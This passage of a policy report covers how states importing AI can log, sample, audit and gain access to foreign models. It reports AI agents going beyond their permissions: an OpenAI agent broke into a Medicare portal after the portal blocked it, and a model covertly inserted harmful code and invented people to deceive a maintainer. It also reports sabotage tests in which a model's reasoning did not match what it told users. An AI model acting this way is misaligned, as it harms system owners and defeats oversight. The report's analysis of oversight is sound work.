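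The ministry might alter the log after a scandal. To make changes detectable, the gateway can give each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. The ministry could still recalculate all the fingerprints, so an outside body should receive a copy of the latest one every day.

No one can read every case. If the software handles 10,000 cases a month and the reviewers can read 400, they might start with the 200 in which a filter blocked the request, another model answered or the clinician disagreed. They would then draw 200 at random from the other 9,800. Suppose they find 30 serious errors in the first group and 2 in the random sample. Each random case represents 49 others like it, counting itself, so the estimate is

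30 + 2 × (9,800/200) = 128 errors, or 1.3% of cases.

Treating all 400 as a single sample would give 8%, about six times too high. The estimate is still rough, because 2 errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate from 0.12% to 3.6%, which puts the monthly total between about 40 and 380. A ministry that reviewed only refusals and disagreements would miss about three quarters of the estimated errors, which are in cases where nothing had looked wrong.

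Suppose that in one of those two errors, the software recommended routine screening in three years when the smear result meant the patient needed a second test. The clinician agreed, and an agent entered the date in the patient's file. The ministry searches its log for the same model name and guideline, finds 11 similar cases and calls those patients back. It then sends a report without names to a national body, which can look for the same error in other hospitals' reports and approach the developer on behalf of all the hospitals. The ministry should decide beforehand what counts as serious, for example harm to a patient's health, an unauthorised change to a file or an agent reaching data outside its task.

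| Question | What the ministry's log shows | What only the developer or host can add |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The name in the reply | Evidence of the weights and software that ran |
| What did the model receive and return? | The full text that passed through the gateway | The full reasoning and the filters' scores |
| What did the agent do? | Its tool calls and their results | Its reasoning between steps |
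| Did a person check the answer? | The clinician's decision, but not how carefully they thought about it | Nothing |
| Why did the model make the error? | Clues from similar cases | Training data and internal activity |
| Did it happen elsewhere? | Only within the ministry | Other customers' reports and any text it kept |
| Did the developer already know? | Nothing | Its internal test results and incident reports |

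The ministry has to ask the company quickly to preserve the text of a case, because Anthropic and AWS keep some customers' text for about 30 days. If the ministry reviews its log once a month, the company may have deleted the text of a case from early in the month before anyone reads the log entry. A weekly review leaves about three weeks to make the request. Whether a foreign court can demand the ministry's own copy depends on who stores it and where.

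### The Medicare intrusion

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how much an importing state can miss. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June (still 18 June in California, the date most accounts give), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

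IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports the company's account. The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency, then turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal. The portal blocked it several times, according to the news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. The agent then found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

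OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion at the time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began to search its records of earlier runs for similar behaviour. It had documented the intrusion by 12 August but took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

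That notice arrived by email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency. They took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, 88 days after the intrusion. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September.

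The company's account also changed. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September gave the same assurance while staff were still checking their logs. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI still maintained that the model had not accessed individual patient records.

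Accounts of what happened on the other websites also differ. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the agents' contact with three of them "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that its agents had found an exposed access key in Victoria and used it to query a health reporting system, and that a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales had returned configuration data and operational logs. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible.

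Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare intrusion public on 24 September, and his department opened a rapid review the same day. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to examine reporting duties, the responsibilities of AI companies and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

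On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry into AI that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. The search went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

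Kwon also described new real-time monitoring of models in training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring let OpenAI warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion in Australia. Australia has to rely on both companies' accounts of what they found, because the companies hold the transcripts.

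Most of what has emerged since the hearing has come from the government. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but Albanese avoided the question when a journalist asked him.

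### Which Australian records could have shown it sooner

Services Australia had logs of some kind, since its staff were using them in September to check OpenAI's account. If those logs went back to June, they may have contained traces of the intrusion for almost three months. The web server's log would probably have shown a run of refused requests followed by some unusual ones that succeeded. That pattern alone is a poor alarm, because automated programs probe public websites all day and busy teams learn to ignore such probes.

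A log of the programs that start on the server would have been more useful, because a page for statistical reports has little reason to launch system commands. A list of new files would also have been more useful, because the agent created a small test file and read it back. On a website that only publishes statistics, unexpected files should be rare enough for someone to look at each one.

AIHW's log could also have helped, since the agent had failed there shortly before. Failing at one health agency and then getting into another is more suspicious than either event alone, but someone has to compare the two logs to notice the pattern. The match might not have been obvious, because OpenAI's agents reached AIHW through other companies' browsing and download services, which can hide the original network address.

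Australia already had a central place to report cyber incidents, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The Australian National Audit Office found that government bodies accounted for 31% of the incidents reported to ASD in 2022–23. These reports cover only incidents that agencies noticed. In the same audit, Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations on how it managed cyber incidents.

An alarm in June could have led Services Australia to close the security hole that month, even without knowing who had used it. The agency would still have needed information from OpenAI to learn that the intruder was a model looking for spending figures rather than a criminal looking for patients' records.

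### Duties to report

A state that cannot see a developer's records can require the developer to report information from them. The European Union and California already do this, and New York will from January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
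| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
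| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Australia's planned law | Possibly misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | Not set | The Australian government | "Significant penalties", possibly criminal ones | Bill due in 2027 |

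The EU's duty covers any developer, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the European market. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. California's applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue can be fined. A Chinese developer could fall under all three laws, though it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no local office or assets.

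None of the three would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Australia. Nobody died in the Medicare intrusion, and it was far from a catastrophe, so it would probably not have met California's threshold or New York's. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI was running this one internally. Even if the intrusion had met one of the thresholds, the report would have gone to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or New York, who might not have passed it on to Canberra.

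The deadlines would have made some difference. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU voluntary code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, all well before 10 September. But each period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the 54 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's internal record of it. Shortening that gap would take better monitoring by the developer or the website's operator.

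Fines may do little to change how large AI companies behave. California's maximum fine is about what OpenAI was spending every two days on its search for past incidents. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that almost no fine is large enough to deter companies this rich, and that their leaders should face criminal liability. The EU's fines, which can reach 3% of turnover, are a more serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size.

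Australia's review leaned towards stronger penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes its recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour even if nobody was hurt. That definition could have covered the Medicare intrusion. The review also asked officials to explore a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date.

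Harsh penalties can discourage early reports, because a company that fears prosecution will want its lawyers to establish every fact first. The review therefore also suggested protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's limits on how agencies may use information that cyberattack victims give them. Protections that are too broad could shelter a negligent developer. One solution would be to bar the government from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the company liable for anything investigators find independently.

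A fast report also has to reach the right people. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a new vulnerability within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years in the past. OpenAI's email went unread for 36 hours, which is too long by that measure. A law can name a single recipient, staffed around the clock, to pass the warning to the affected agency and the national AI safety body at the same time.

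A country with little leverage over developers, such as Rwanda, could write the duty into its contracts instead. For example, a contract could require Anthropic to report any serious incident with Claude to the health ministry within a few days. But a contract binds only the supplier that signed it. Services Australia didn't need to be OpenAI's customer for an OpenAI agent to break into its website. In a case like that, only a law would give the victim a right to be told.

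## Obtaining deeper access from a foreign developer

An ordinary account and the health ministry's logs do not let the regulator in Kigali switch off Claude's filters, read its full reasoning or examine its weights. Those require Anthropic's cooperation. The regulator could ask for access, make it a condition of a purchase or demand it by law. It could also rely on a foreign institute that already has access, or on auditors Anthropic has let in.

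### Britain's voluntary agreements

Britain's AISI is the main working example of getting access by asking. It tests American models before their release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the developers' goodwill.

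That goodwill has given it much more than a customer gets. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public cannot use and internal security information. The researchers also had early safeguards and data on the classifiers while they looked for ways around both, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

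AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what such access can produce. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but released it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so most governments could not test it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports on short tasks and cyber ranges. In the short tasks, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

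AISI gave the model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the attack three times, and no earlier model had completed it at all. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

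AISI retested the model in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The improvement on "The Last Ones", from three successes in ten to six, could be luck, because the 95% confidence intervals (7–65% and 26–88%) overlap widely. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before. Neither range had active defenders or penalised the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

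AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a different kind of test, on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In 297 scenarios, the models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. No model began to sabotage the research without prompting. AISI then gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already started. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

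When the work history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know the cause. The regulator in Kigali could not have checked for this mismatch without the full reasoning.

Even AISI appears to have had limited access, judging by its two posts. They describe tests of behaviour but mention no study of the weights or internal activity, and they do not give the terms of access. This makes the sabotage result harder to interpret. AISI found that every model could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so the models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Anthropic checked for this in Mythos Preview by suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness, but AISI reports no similar check.

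### How Britain lost access and got it back

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. OpenAI had recently let AISI test GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic gave no public reason. Ticong notes that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to American organisations, yet AISI was allowed to test it. AISI ran those tests with internet access and without the provider's cyber safeguards, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent tried to covertly insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer, but a person rejected the code. Anthropic then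 paused some external cyber evaluations, but nobody has shown that this is why it withheld the next model.

The White House then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Britain had no tribunal to appeal to and no penalty to impose, so its ministers lobbied the American government and the companies.

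This worked within weeks. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats this as a reversal of American policy. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan says that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An American export order like the one in June could also cut off testers.

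AISI has since used its access for a harder test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results for "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with working defences and no path deliberately left open for an attacker. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

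This range had automated protection but still no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The regulator in Kigali could not have run the same test from an ordinary account, because the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

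### Relying on another country's institute

An importing state such as Rwanda can read AISI's reports for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and note that safety organisations around the world have adopted AISI's testing tools. Importing states can therefore get results, methods and perhaps an early warning without negotiating with a developer.

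It will rarely get the access itself. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from a meeting in November 2026, is typical. Britain and Norway intend to share good practice in testing and exchange knowledge about what advanced models can do, but the statement only commits them to "explore" such cooperation. It does not let Norwegian officials test a model that a developer has lent to AISI.

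AISI, the British government and the developer can each refuse to share a finding, and Rwanda would have no remedy. AISI also chooses its tests with British risks in mind. A simulated attack on a company network is relevant to a hospital in Kigali, but AISI has little reason to test medical advice in Kinyarwanda. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it, though there is no evidence that AISI has done this.

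Rwanda could make the arrangement more useful by sending AISI a few hundred clinical questions in Kinyarwanda, with answers that Rwandan doctors have checked, and asking it to include them in its next pre-release evaluation. AISI would get test questions in a language it probably cannot test well, and Rwanda would learn something about a model before Rwandan clinics start using it.

### Conditions of public purchase

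A ministry can also ask for access when it buys a service. The contract might require the developer to provide log probabilities, a test account with the filters off, notice of changes to the model and the results of the developer's own tests in the country's languages. The ministry would have to let the regulator use these rights, or only the ministry, which chose the product, would be able to test it.

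The supplier can refuse by not bidding or by striking out the clause. The ministry can then choose another supplier if one of similar quality exists. If the supplier signs and later breaks its promise, the ministry can withhold payment or end the contract, but if its clinics depend on the software, this may harm them more than the supplier.

Rwanda's bargaining position is weak because its agreement with Anthropic includes API credits, and it cannot threaten to withhold payment for usage the credits cover. It would do better to ask for deeper access before the ministry builds software around Claude, or to negotiate jointly with other countries. The access it can obtain also depends on which company signs the contract. If the ministry buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS can promise logs and a fixed region, but only Anthropic can provide a version of the model without its filters or explain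 how it trained the model.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives it a legal right to ask for deeper access, and the Act also binds foreign developers. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include help with chemical or biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) summarises the Office's powers, which build on one another.

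| Step | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from the developer | It needs them to judge whether the developer is complying |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | The information was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
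| Measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure |

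The Commission can talk to the developer before it requests access or orders a measure. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct.

Article 92 is the closest any importing state has come to a legal right to inspect the internals of a foreign model. It mentions source code but not weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include the weights or a way to study them, but a developer could challenge that reading in court. The Commission could get API access more quickly, but it would have to insist on access without the filters to learn more than a customer can.

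A developer can refuse an evaluation and pay the fine, or leave the European market. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, says blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine even if the company has broken no other rule. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission's stronger penalty, keeping the model off the market, would also hurt every European business that uses it.

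### What the Commission has done so far

The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Developers of the riskiest models got extra questions.

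It is unclear whether these requests were binding. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from formal decisions. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. However, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, without mentioning this distinction. The companies replied, so the question has not had to be resolved.

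The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the AI Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She says the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

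In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody knows yet how much access that article will provide in practice.

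The companies could also argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another reason the Act might apply, which is that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject both reasons, the EU could demand access to released models but have no authority over the experimental ones that caused the incidents.

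The Commission also needs people who can use the access. According to The Next Web, the unit with these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 people work on AI safety. The Commission also plans a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, which its research centre will build with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Auditors inside the company

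In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and can talk to the engineers. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which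 the model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

This access is deeper than what AISI describes in its Mythos Preview tests, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and provides access according to what it thinks each assessment needs. OpenAI names no foreign government as a participant. The American government has an indirect role, since OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that American AI companies signed in September. An importing state can read the public reports, but it has no right to choose the questions or see what the evaluators leave out, and it could only object if OpenAI ended the agreements.

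The EU could gain a larger role because Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, such as a group like METR, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office asked for advice on how independent and qualified such evaluators should be. A useful rule would let a developer choose from a list of approved auditors but require the auditor to send its full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

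### Studying a model without handing over the weights

Developers have a good reason to refuse white-box access, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Casper and colleagues, who argued for deeper audits in 2024, proposed technical, physical and legal protections to reduce this risk. They argued that an auditor can study the weights without taking a copy.

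The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to work under supervision at the developer's offices. The auditor uses the company's computers, from which large files can't be copied, and the company checks what leaves the building. The embedded evaluators' work is the largest trial of this arrangement so far. The auditor can follow up a surprising result the same afternoon and ask an engineer about it. But the company sees which questions the auditor asks, and a small country would have to keep scarce experts in San Francisco for months.

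With remote queries, the auditor sends the developer's server a short program that names the internal values to read or change. The server runs the program on the model and returns the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University in Boston, already does this for large open-weight models. The method therefore works technically, but a company might not allow it on a secret model, because the internal values could help a competitor copy the model.

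Limiting how much data leaves the server can prevent theft of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. If the server releases at most 100 megabytes a day, copying the model would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The auditor could still receive thousands of test results every day. The limit does not protect smaller secrets, such as the model's design, so the developer would probably want to approve some queries in advance.

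Secure enclaves can protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's test questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while the computer works on it, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the auditor supplies the encrypted questions. Before they release their keys, both check an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the scores. Because the developer never sees the questions, the auditor does not have to download the model to keep them secret, as CAISI did with Chinese models.

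OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI. They used GPT-2, a small model that has long been public, and a public set of biology questions, so the pilot demonstrated the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and the protected system would have to include all of them and the connections between them.

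Enclaves also depend on trust in the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them. They suit a fixed test better than open-ended research, because both sides have to agree in advance on the code and what it may release. The auditor needs evidence that the model in the enclave is the one that customers use. If the servers that customers use produced attestations too, the auditor could compare the fingerprints of the weights, but the developer would have to set this up.

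### How much power importing states have

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that importing states have little power over American or Chinese developers and should stop trying to use it. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is effective on paper, but he expects that if a rule seriously burdens a developer, the developer will ask Washington for help and Europe will back down for fear of retaliation. He also thinks this kind of regulation works best when few people are paying attention, but AI is now a matter of national strategy. He concludes that countries should spend their money and political capital on protecting themselves against misuse and economic harm.

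Recent events partly support him. A White House request was enough to threaten AISI's access, although Britain is a close ally. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its new powers over AI models.

But importing states have had some success. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and Anthropic agreed in June, before the Commission could compel it. IAPP reports that OpenAI had already given the Commission access to a new model. Virkkunen's public statement that access would become mandatory in August may have helped, though Anthropic may also have wanted European help fixing the security flaws its model could find. Britain has a smaller market than the EU, but it recovered its access within weeks. Its institute,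 AISI, is the best-funded public body that regularly tests these models. AISI gives developers free expert testing, and its findings have improved their safeguards.

Leicht's objection is also stronger against rules that change how developers train their models than against requests to examine them. A developer can let an institute test a finished model for two weeks without redesigning anything. White-box access is a bigger demand because it puts trade secrets at risk, and no importing state has yet shown that it can overcome a refusal to grant it. Testing also helps with the protection that Leicht recommends. For example, AISI's results led Britain's cybersecurity centre to warn organisations about their defences.

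Neither reply helps Rwanda much, because the country has a small market and no testing institute that developers value. Rwanda could seek influence by joining with its neighbours, as EU members do, or by becoming the place where developers learn how their models perform in African clinics. Anthropic already has a reason to want that knowledge, since it has agreed to support the ministry's work on cervical cancer and malaria.

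## What a state can inspect and stop when the servers are on its territory

Rwanda's bargaining position might improve if the servers were in Rwanda. If the health ministry used a copy of Claude running in a Kigali data centre, inspectors could enter the building and a Rwandan court could give orders to its operators. Anthropic's own API does not offer hosting in Rwanda, but many governments are paying for domestic data centres, hoping to gain this kind of control. The control they get depends on who runs the building, what the law lets inspectors demand and whether anyone there can read the model's weights.

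### Why compute is easier to govern than a model

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is a good target for governments partly because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that need permits, cooling and a lot of power. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each can do per second.

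The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips. This gives power to the countries where those companies are based, which do not include Rwanda.

The other three properties help any host state, but more with overseeing how a model is trained than how people use it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that running a single copy of a trained model takes relatively little compute, which makes it very hard to find every computer running one. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but they don't show which models it runs. To find out, the state depends on reports from the owner or its own inspections.

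### Location, owner and chips

"Domestic compute" can mean that the data centre is in the country, that a domestic company runs it or that the chips come from a domestic supplier. Each gives a state a different power. A state can send inspectors to a data centre on its territory or cut off the electricity. It can give orders to the managers of a domestic company even when the servers are abroad. The chip supplier's home state can delay new chips, as American export controls did with Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

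Few countries have cloud data centres with AI chips on their territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) worldwide. Only 132 of them, in 33 countries, had AI chips.

Many countries with data centres rely on foreign companies to run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share by value was 56%. Outside China, companies from the host country operated 11% of the total value. The researchers could not identify the operator for another 36%, but even if all of those were local firms, American companies would have about as large a share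 as local ones.

These figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, projects in China are hard to count, and spending is only a proxy for computing power. But they show why a government that pays for a data center should not assume it will control what happens inside. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law lets a state claim authority over conduct on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Rwanda and the United States could therefore both give orders to an American company running servers in Kigali.

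### Five ways to host a model

The table compares five arrangements. It assumes the state has a law allowing inspectors to enter data centres and demand records. Without such a law, the operator can refuse.

| Arrangement | Enter the site | Read logs | Verify the model version | Examine the weights | Stop the service | Keep it running if the developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model on foreign servers | No | Only those of its own users | No, but it can test for changes | No | Only by blocking access | No |
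| Foreign model in a domestic data centre owned by a foreign cloud company | Yes | Those the company keeps, though foreign law may get in the way | Only with the company's help | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, at that site | No |
| Foreign model with encrypted weights under a domestic operator | Yes | The operator's, but text only if someone records it outside the encrypted area | Yes, if the hardware's signed statement covers the weights | No | Yes, at that site | Only if someone else can release the keys |
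| Open-weight model on domestic servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | Yes | Yes, but not copies elsewhere | Yes |
| Domestic model on domestic servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a legal power to demand them | Yes | Yes, if the law lets another company take over |

The biggest gain from moving a foreign model into the country is the power to stop it. But if the state shuts down the servers in Kigali, for example, a ministry's software may be able to switch to an endpoint in Virginia, so a stop order also has to cover the customers or the network. The state also has to consider that its own clinics would lose the service at the same time.

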